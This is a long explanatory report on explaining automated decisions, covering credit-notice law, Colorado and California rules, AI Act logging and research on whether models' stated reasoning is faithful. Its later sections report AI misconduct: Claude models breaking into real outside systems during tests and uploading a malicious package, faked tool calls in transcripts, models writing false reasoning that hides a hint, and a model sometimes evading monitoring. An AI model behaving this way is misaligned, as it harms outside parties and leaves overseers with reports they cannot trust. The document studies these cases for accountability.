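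Under Circular 2023-03, a lender could not tick the nearest item on the checklists of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms if the real reason was something else. In one of the CFPB's examples, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, and the lender writes "insufficient projected income", which most applicants would believe even though it is wrong.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, in a batch of 67 documents. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the agency's reasons, nobody can claim to have relied on guidance that went beyond the law, and even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. These general grounds did not require the CFPB to find that either circular had misread the act.

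The withdrawal had a limited effect because the rules the circulars interpreted remain in force. The commentary still requires reasons that match the factors scored and makes no exception for complex models. Regulation B's notes on the sample forms, which CustomsMobile reproduces, still provide that ticking a listed reason is not enough if the lender did not use that factor. A bank would find little support in the text for arguing that its model was too complex to explain. But the commentary does not mention approximations, so lenders no longer have an official statement that they must validate them.

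Regulation B has since changed in a way that affects what Marta can do with a reason once she has it. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, concerns disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers. Disparate impact is discrimination through a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group much more than others. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the rule removed every reference to disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, though courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the act.

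Suppose the bank admits in its letter that Marta's postcode counted against her. Before July she could have argued under Regulation B that using postcodes shut out a protected group, whatever the bank intended. She may now have to show that the bank treated her differently because of her ethnicity or another protected trait, and a list of four factors is poor evidence of that. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued over the changes on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Regulators are still concerned about proxies, and in November PYMNTS reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices.

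### Colorado and California from January 2027

Outside credit, American law has mostly lacked a general duty to explain automated decisions. Colorado and California will begin to fill that gap on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaces SB 24-205, a broad AI act passed in 2024 that never took effect. The new act is much narrower. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it dropped risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care, among other things. California's rules are regulations under its consumer privacy act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares them with Colorado's.

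| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone doing business in the state who uses a covered tool, including small firms and nonprofits | Businesses above a threshold, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 consumers or households |
| Which tools count | Those whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome | Those that make a decision without meaningful human involvement |
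| Which decisions | Lending, jobs, housing, education, health care, insurance, essential public services and benefits | Lending, jobs, housing, education, health care |
| Notice in advance | That the business uses such a tool, and how to learn more | Also the data that affect the output, the role of any human, and the right to opt out |
| Explanation afterwards | Within 30 days of a bad outcome, a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it | On request, the tool's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output, and how the business used that output |
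| Challenge | Correction of wrong data, and human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" | An opt-out, or an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision |

Colorado's act covers more decisions than California's, because a lending decision stays covered even if a loan officer thinks carefully about the score, but it requires less explanation. A refused applicant is entitled to learn the tool's role and, on request, its name, version and developer and the types, categories and sources of data it used. The act does not entitle her to the reasons for the tool's output. The phrase "principal factors" appears only in the definition of human review, which requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand them. A job applicant in Denver could learn that a named product scored her CV and that the employer relied on the score, without learning why it was low. The act entitles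 applicants to categories of data, plus instructions for requesting the personal data itself. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), in *American Banker*, describes a stronger duty, under which banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them.

Marta would do better than the job applicant because she can rely on both laws. Her bank already owes her reasons under Regulation B, and Colorado accepts the federal notice in place of its own if the federal notice also meets the state's requirements. The bank could add a short statement that a model influenced the refusal and explain how she can use her rights. In a comment letter, the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, welcomed standards in Colorado's August draft rules for when a federal notice is enough (AFSA, 2026).

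Colorado requires a human reviewer to have training and the authority to override the decision, to consider the relevant evidence, and not to default to the tool's output. But a business has to offer a review only where that is commercially reasonable. The state adopted rules under the act by early December, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they set out when a company can decline. A business may also decide for itself to withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the applicant, whereas under the GDPR an authority or court makes that decision.

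Enforcement is the weakest part. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties and consumer rights, and until 2030 a business will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins, if the attorney general thinks correction is possible. In October the US Chamber of Commerce complained about the lack of a grace period. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, quotes the state's assurance that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and objects that the assurance is not binding. An applicant could fairly object that it is too lenient, since a careless explanation is neither egregious nor intentional. The act may also take effect later than January. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that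 a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

California's right of access comes closer to an explanation of one person's result. A business must disclose how the tool processed that person's data to generate the output, including the parameters, which resembles the European "procedure and principles actually applied". Fewer people can use the California right, partly because the rules don't apply if a human who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A business also need not offer an opt-out or an appeal for a hiring or admissions tool that only assesses applicants' ability to perform, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully. The underlying privacy act also exempts personal information that banks collect under federal financial privacy law, so Marta's loan application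 would probably fall outside the rules.

### Describing a system or explaining a decision

Australia imposes a much lighter duty. From 10 December 2026, organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use, and what kinds of decisions the programs make or substantially contribute to, where a decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. A bank could comply by stating there that it scores loan applications using income, debts and address. It would write this statement before Marta applied and use the same one for every customer. She or a journalist might learn from it that the bank uses addresses, but she could not learn whether hers had affected the decision.

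The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then relaxed Article 22, so that companies can take most solely automated decisions without a contract, a specific law or explicit consent. But they must give people information about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The act does not specify how much information they must give. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* when deciding this, but they do not have to follow it.

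## What does a log of a decision show, and what does it leave out?

If an explanation has to match the procedure "actually applied", a record of that procedure seems a natural source. For some early AI programs, the record was enough. Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, using several hundred if-then rules written with doctors. When MYCIN prompted for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was evaluating. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it.

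These answers were faithful by design, because MYCIN displayed the same rules it ran. If Marta's bank refused anyone whose debts exceeded half their income, a log entry showing that rule and her debts and income would completely explain the refusal, but would not necessarily justify it. In 1983 the computer scientist William Clancey pointed out that MYCIN's rules often left out the medical reasons behind them. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for young children but did not include the reason, which is that the drug can stain their developing teeth.

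The equivalent record for a deep network is a list of activations, the numbers its units produced for one application. A typical entry might read "layer 4, unit 317: 0.62". The list is exact, but it doesn't explain the decision by itself. Organisations therefore mostly log events around the network, such as what data went in and what score came out.

### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For systems listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, this requirement applies from December 2027. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and events that the provider and the deployer need to monitor it.

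The article sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. As Mahale points out, the article sets no such minimum for credit scoring, so the provider of a credit model can largely decide how much detail to log, as long as the logs serve the general purposes.

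Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers have the same duty under *Article 26* (European Commission online text), although banks keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Providers must also keep the system's technical documentation for ten years. A job applicant who suspects after a year that software misjudged her might find that the provider still has the general description of the system but has deleted the logs of her case.

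*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* lets an authority that gives reasons obtain the logs a provider controls. Marta can't use this provision herself, but she could ask the bank for her personal data under the GDPR, or complain to an authority and hope it requests the logs.

Technical standards could settle what a log must contain, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. But the Commission specified no log contents of its own in its request to the European standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec. It asked them to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12", which, as Mahale observes, refers them back to the Act. The draft, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. Drafts at that stage are not public, so Mahale could not determine whether it requires more detail than the Act does. ISO/IEC 24970, a separate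 international standards project, also covers logging by AI systems.

Some companies may struggle to meet even the six-month minimum. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, most mid-sized firms have record-keeping policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI systems they use.

### Which questions a log can answer

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented case in which a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, with which instructions and settings, who approved its release, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations this information is spread across developers' tools, configuration files and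 emails. The paper proposes keeping it in one chronological ledger, with approvals recorded next to the technical changes they authorised.

With such a ledger, Marta's bank could answer many questions about her refusal, but not all of them.

| Question | Where the bank would find the answer |
|---|---|
| Which model scored Marta, and when? | Version number, settings and time |
| What data did the model receive? | The figures as they reached the model |
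| Who approved the model and the cut-off? | Sign-offs, with names and dates |
| Did a loan officer review the score? | Record of the review and any override |
| Did her postcode lower the score? | Not in the log; the bank must run the model again with a different postcode |
| Should her postcode have counted? | Not in the log; this depends on law and policy |

The second row would be enough to correct a refusal based on wrong data. The fifth row requires an experiment, but the log still matters because the bank can run the experiment properly only if it has kept the exact inputs and the same version of the model.

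Researchers rarely record enough for this kind of test. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of trading agents, which are language models that read market news and place orders. It lists ten kinds of record needed to reconstruct a single decision, and finds no study that kept all ten. The studies most often recorded the agent's stated reasons, which the paper ranks as the weakest evidence, and least often recorded whether the agent would make the same decision again from identical inputs.

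Even a complete log may be too long for most people to read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning an agent's log into a readable account. The method breaks the agent's task into requirements and checks, for each one, whether the agent acted as if it was met and whether anything in the log supports that. Suppose an agent at Marta's bank had to confirm her income, but went on to assess the loan without getting an income figure from any register or document. The account would show the mismatch, and Marta could use it to contest the decision.

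Human and automated evaluators judged these accounts more faithful than ones a language model wrote when simply asked to explain the log. But Vineis and colleagues call an account "faithful" if it matches the log. If the log doesn't record what drove the model's choice at a particular step, an account can match the log perfectly and still omit that information.

### Finding the decisive step

Agents make causes harder to trace because each step can affect later ones. Ren and colleagues cite a benchmark of failed runs in which several agents worked together. The best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

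Part of the difficulty is deciding what "decisive" means. Mahale's simulated process, discussed earlier in connection with Article 86, is an example. It has four steps, each producing a 0 or a 1. The first and third affect nothing. The second, the retrieval, is equally likely to produce either value. The fourth, the action, copies the retrieval's value nine times out of ten and otherwise reverses it. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and action values.

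In the run Mahale works through, the retrieval and the action both produced 1, so the outcome was 1. An investigator can measure a step's influence by choosing its value again at random and subtracting the actual outcome from the average outcome that results. But the investigator first has to decide how the later steps should respond to the new value.

One option is to redraw the later steps at random too. If the investigator redraws the retrieval, the average outcome falls to 0.5, so the retrieval scores −0.5. If the investigator redraws the first step, the retrieval is redrawn as well because it comes later, and the average outcome again falls to 0.5. The first step therefore also scores −0.5, although it has no influence. Mahale proves that these two scores are equal in every run of the process, so more repetitions would not help tell the steps apart.

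The later steps can instead reuse their random draws from the original run. The first step then scores exactly 0 and the retrieval still scores −0.5, which is more sensible. This measure fails in the one run in ten in which the action reverses the retrieval, producing 0 when the retrieval produces 1 and 1 when it produces 0. The outcome is then 0.5 either way, so the retrieval scores exactly 0 even though it affects the outcome directly. If the investigator holds the action at its original value and redraws only the retrieval, the average outcome changes by 0.25.

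The table gives the scores for the original run and for a reversed run in which the retrieval produced 1 and the action 0.

| Step | Original run, fresh draws | Original run, reused draws | Reversed run, reused draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (no influence) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Third (no influence) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.45 |

The retrieval scores exactly zero only because it and the action count equally towards the outcome. Mahale tried five other weightings and never got an exact zero. But a nonzero score can also mislead. If the retrieval counted for 60% and the action for 40%, the same arithmetic would give the retrieval −0.1 in a reversed run and −0.5 in an ordinary one.

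A step that involves no chance also scores zero, because redrawing it always produces the same value. The cut-off at Marta's bank is one such step. It turned her score of 0.27 into a refusal, but this method would show it as having no influence.

The investigator needs the original random draws to interpret a zero. In Mahale's process, the action copies the retrieval if its draw is below 0.9, and in the original run the draw was 0.77. If the log showed a draw of 0.95, the investigator would know that the action had reversed the retrieval and that two real effects might have cancelled out. Language models also use random draws, usually to choose each word according to a list of probabilities.

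Mahale's proposed specification for agent logs therefore includes a key from which an investigator can regenerate every draw. It also includes the order of the steps, their inputs and outputs, and any outside data they read. Adding the key takes almost no resources when developers design a system, but they can't recover the draws later if they left it out. The list of probabilities behind each word takes the most resources to record. Without it, an investigator could still estimate each step's influence, but less precisely. The AI Act doesn't require any of this detail.

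Mahale built the process to expose these problems, and its steps are little more than coin tosses. Nobody knows how often such cancellations occur in real systems. Mahale also planned to test whether the records companies keep today show which steps caused a decision. The test needed a live system in a regulated business, but none was available, so Mahale published the plan without running the test.

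### Rerunning, trusting and obtaining records

An investigator may be unable to repeat a run exactly, even if the log records the random draws. Mahale cites a 2025 experiment in which Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a language model the same prompt 1,000 times, on a setting meant to remove randomness, and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), then began to diverge. They differed because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Software that corrects for this made all 1,000 answers identical, but a rerun is still reliable only on the same hardware and software versions.

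Agents' decisions are even harder to rerun, because an investigator can't repeat a payment just to see what would have happened, and a credit register may have changed since the original run. A simple scoring network is easier to rerun because it involves no random draws, so if Marta's bank uses one, it mainly needs to keep the old version of the model.

Someone may also have altered the record. Developers can sign a log cryptographically, so that any later edit is detectable. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed records for AI agents that write software. They work for JFrog, a company that makes software development tools. They acknowledge that a signature doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the log, or prove that the log was complete or true when the developer signed it. They mention an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models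 broke into outside systems during tests. The reviewers found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Records from outside the system give some protection against this. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, a trading agent's records show that it bought 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. A signature on the agent's records would not have revealed the difference.

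The evidence may also be split between several companies. Jankov and Piernot note in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the thresholds that shaped the result. The supplier may have some of that information, but the AI Act requires each party to keep only the logs under its own control, so perhaps nobody has the whole record.

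Some suppliers also withhold part of what their models write. By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered language models that gave customers a summary of the stated reasoning instead of the full text. According to Anthropic's documentation at the time, a different model wrote the summary. A bank that used such a service would be logging one model's description of another model's reasoning. It could not check what the summary had left out, and even the full reasoning might not have revealed what drove the answer.

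### Investigating four incidents

Anthropic can read its models' full reasoning, and it relied heavily on this to investigate incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the attacks mainly to this error. The models' stated reasoning repeatedly described the real systems as part of the exercise, and the company concluded that the models had believed this.

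In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based solely on what they said. By then it had found a fourth incident. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a batch of runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which contain the models' reasoning, actions and results. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which turned up no further incident of similar severity.

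For three of the incidents, Anthropic also ran experiments that started from the transcripts. In the most worrying incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from that run separately and asked whether it looked real or simulated. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In the original run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise these signs, but during the task it mostly interpreted them as part of the simulation.

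Anthropic then edited the transcript and reran the model from just before it committed to the upload. With stronger evidence that the system was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. That share should have fallen sharply if the model had acted only because it believed the system was simulated. The belief did make some difference, because when Anthropic inserted a line stating unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

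In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that a second model, an internal research model, had stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. But when Anthropic also reran this model from several points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so the good outcome may have been luck. Although accurate, the transcript recorded only one of the ways the run could have gone.

These experiments also have weaknesses. Another Claude model had to simulate the responses of outside systems, and because the reruns began partway through, the model may just have continued what it was already doing. Anthropic also stopped runs to question Mythos 5 directly, but the answers depended on how it asked. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in general, and 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note. Anthropic found no single cause in the model's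 training. It was also investigating its own products, though it has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

Anthropic also tested whether automated monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors that review a model's stated reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated led the monitors to the same conclusion.

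## Does a model's stated reasoning reveal what drove its answer?

A bank could wrongly believe what a model writes about its own decision, as Anthropic's monitors did. Suppose Marta's bank replaces its scoring network with a language model. The model writes that she earns €30,000 and owes €20,000, so her debts are two-thirds of her income, above the bank's limit of half. It then recommends refusal. The text looks like the reason for the decision. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments to measure how often such text is faithful to what drove the decision.

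### Working or afterthought

A language model writes one token at a time. To choose each token, it runs everything written so far through its layers and gets a probability for each possible next token. The number of layers is fixed, so one pass can do only a limited number of calculations that build on one another. If the model writes down an intermediate result, the next pass can start from it. For example, to work out Marta's average spending from 24 monthly statements, the model might need to write running totals.

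Developers can get stated reasoning from a model by asking it to think step by step. They can also train a model on problems with known answers and reward it when its final answer is right. This makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that tend to precede right answers. Neither method checks whether the text describes the computation that produced the answer.

The text may therefore contain steps that the answer depends on, like the running totals. Or the model's first pass over Marta's file may already have determined the refusal, with the text then written to fit. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call such text post-hoc reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, and point out that text can come before an answer without causing it.

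Post-hoc reasoning can still be accurate, because the internal process that produces the answer might also produce a correct description of how the model reached it. But the answer would be the same even if the description were wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the network worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. This description was plausible but left out the lookup table.

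### Damaging the text

If a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning, damaging that reasoning should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this on a model with 175 billion weights, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they collected 100 samples of reasoning, which averaged four sentences each. They then cut each sample short at every possible point, including before the first sentence, and asked the model for a final answer.

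How often the reasoning changed the model's answer depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got at least 82% of those science questions right without reasoning.

In a second test, another model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. One algebra problem asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, if 30% owned a television and 24% of those owned four or more. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the options. The written steps clearly had some effect on its answer. The two tests ranked the eight sets of tasks in almost the same order.

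Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks, probably because they could answer more of the questions without it.

The bank could try the second test on Marta's case by changing "two-thirds" to "one-third" in the model's text. If the recommendation switched to approval, the calculation mattered. If the model still recommended refusal, something else may have driven the decision, or the model may have used the original figures instead of the false sentence, as a careful loan officer would.

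The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (CoT stands for chain of thought) bases an objection on this ambiguity. In its thought experiment, an experimenter takes control of your voice, makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then lets you finish the sentence about which language people speak in Paris. If you say "French", you contradict the words you were made to say, and the experimenter records you as unfaithful. Lanham's tests do show when an answer depends on the text, but they are less informative when the answer stays the same after the text is altered, especially if the question is easy.

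### The hint test

Damaging the text also can't show what the text leaves out, so researchers plant a cause and check whether the model mentions it. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and count how often its reasoning mentions the hint. If the hint switches 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those 200, the mention rate is 25%. This rate describes only the switched answers, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of everything the model writes is faithful.

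Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team ordered the options in their prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position, but their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

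A model can give different answers to the same question, so some switches may happen by chance. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this problem by using only questions the model first answers correctly and pairing them with hints that suggest a wrong answer. The questions are also open-ended, because a model choosing between four options will sometimes pick the hinted one by luck.

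In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They used six types of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a visual pattern marking one option, hidden data listing the answer, code from the grading system, and a message saying the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

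The reasoning that left out the hint was on average much longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The hint was also mentioned less often on harder questions. This is awkward for a lender, because a customer or judge would be most inclined to trust a long, detailed account of a difficult case.

Chen and colleagues expected a model to mention more if it had to rely more on its reasoning, so they trained Claude further on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct results. Relative to its starting value, the mention rate at first rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively, despite much more training.

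In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer. A bank could unintentionally create a similar problem. If it rewards a model for agreeing with past loan decisions, and those decisions were partly based on postcodes, the model may learn to use postcodes while citing debts in its stated reasoning.

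Anthropic acknowledged that these were artificial quiz questions, that it had tested models from only two companies, and that the tasks were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning.

### A wide range of results

Later tests found much higher rates for some models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six categories of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied little with model size but a good deal with the type of hint.

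| Hint | What the model was told | Mention rate across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | It chose this option in a previous conversation | 35.5% |
| Expert opinion | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| Grading system | The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |
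| Position | Nothing, but this option always came first | Not compared (only 186 cases) |

The models mentioned hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to authority or consistency. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which R1 mentioned harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A postcode that helps predict default would be a helpful hint, so if this pattern holds for loans, the model's text might well omit it in Marta's case.

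R1's mention rate in Young's test was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that the automated judge accepted a broader range of mentions. Young's two ways of judging the same cases gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%, so the choice of judge alone can matter a lot. A lender therefore can't assume that a published mention rate for its model applies to loan files.

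Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, although quiz answers may just be too short to mention the hint. The difference matters if a bank keeps the reasoning in its files and sends Marta only the final answer.

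In most hint tests, the hint is part of the user's message, but a model that assesses loans would get much of its information from files and databases. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees. Information about the user's political or ethical preferences came either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. Sometimes a summary stated the preference directly, and at other times the model had to infer it from emails, notes or browsing history.

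The test counted how often a model whose answer followed the preference also stated in its reasoning that it had decided to follow it. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference. They also stated it less often when the information came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with a gap that ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points.

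A lender's model would typically have to infer an applicant's ethnicity from a name or address in a retrieved file, which is the less favourable case on both counts. However, Gema and colleagues studied the preferences of the person asking, and a model may treat the traits of the person it is assessing differently.

Reports on newer commercial models are mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra found that the model could control its reasoning text better than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Anthropic called the stated reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Such reasoning helps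 predict what a model will do next, but Marta needs to know what caused a decision. Reasoning that ends in "refuse" will match the refusal even if it never mentions her postcode.

### Steps that no longer matter

Even when part of a model's stated reasoning influences its answer, the rest may not. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports Ye and colleagues' finding that individual steps stopped influencing the answer about 70% to 85% of the way through. In a loan assessment, the last part of the text is likely to be the summary and recommendation, which a busy reader would turn to first.

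Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. They tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including solving school mathematics problems and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how often deleting a sentence changed the answer for five of the models.

| Model | Film reviews | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
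| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

A model may need its written reasoning even if deleting any single sentence rarely changes its answer. If three sentences each contain enough information to settle the answer, deleting one of them changes nothing. Kimi-K2.5 got 96% of the mathematics problems right with written reasoning and only 2% without it, yet deleting a single sentence almost never changed its answer. A customer who received that text could not tell which of the stated factors had affected the answer.

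Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high figures for o4-mini and R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in which developers reward a model for good results. But they also cite an experiment by Han and colleagues, in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Anthropic's training, by contrast, at first raised the mention rate, which then levelled off. These experiments used different models and different measures of faithfulness, so they don't strictly contradict one another. Training can make a model depend more on the reasoning it writes without making it write down everything that influences its answer. Because the reward depends on the answer, leaving a working shortcut out of the reasoning doesn't reduce it.

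### The case for trusting the text

Several researchers think others have made too much of these results. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that no one knows how a large model really reaches a conclusion, so the experiments can't check whether the stated reasoning matches the real process. They test only whether the answer depends on anything besides that reasoning. The essay argues that it usually does, and that people also leave out some influences when they explain their decisions.

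The essay also argues that the text is worth reading. A model can't fit a long chain of dependent calculations into a single pass, so it has to pass intermediate results through the text it writes. Anyone can read this part of the computation, whereas other methods of studying a network produce long lists of numbers that researchers struggle to interpret. The essay still predicts that models will write misleading reasoning if their training pressures them to hide something.

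Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network performs many calculations at once, so any short account has to leave some out. They ran the test on three small models, and it classified at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. Yet many of the same explanations, in some cases more than half, passed other tests. The hint sometimes influenced the answer through the text of the explanation, even though the text didn't mention it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to emphasise different facts, which might then change its answer.

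They also had the models reason about each question many times. One model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint at least once in 16 attempts, which suggests that it could report the influence but often didn't. When the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern, extra attempts made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving a hint out of an explanation doesn't make the rest of it false. But that distinction helps Marta less, because she gets only one letter. If it leaves out the postcode, she loses her best ground for a challenge, even if every fact it includes played a part in the decision. Barez and colleagues accept that the hint test can overstate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous.

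The strongest experimental evidence for trusting stated reasoning comes from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR suspected that the hints in earlier experiments were too easy, because a model can absorb "the answer is A" in a single pass without needing to write about it. METR gave three models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, together with clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an email containing a riddle and an instruction to add four to its solution. A model that then solved the mathematics problem had almost certainly used the clue.

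Some clues were too hard for a model to use without writing out steps. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard was more lenient than Anthropic's, because a model passed if it worked through the clue without saying that it was using one. When METR required an explicit mention, the models often failed even with hard clues.

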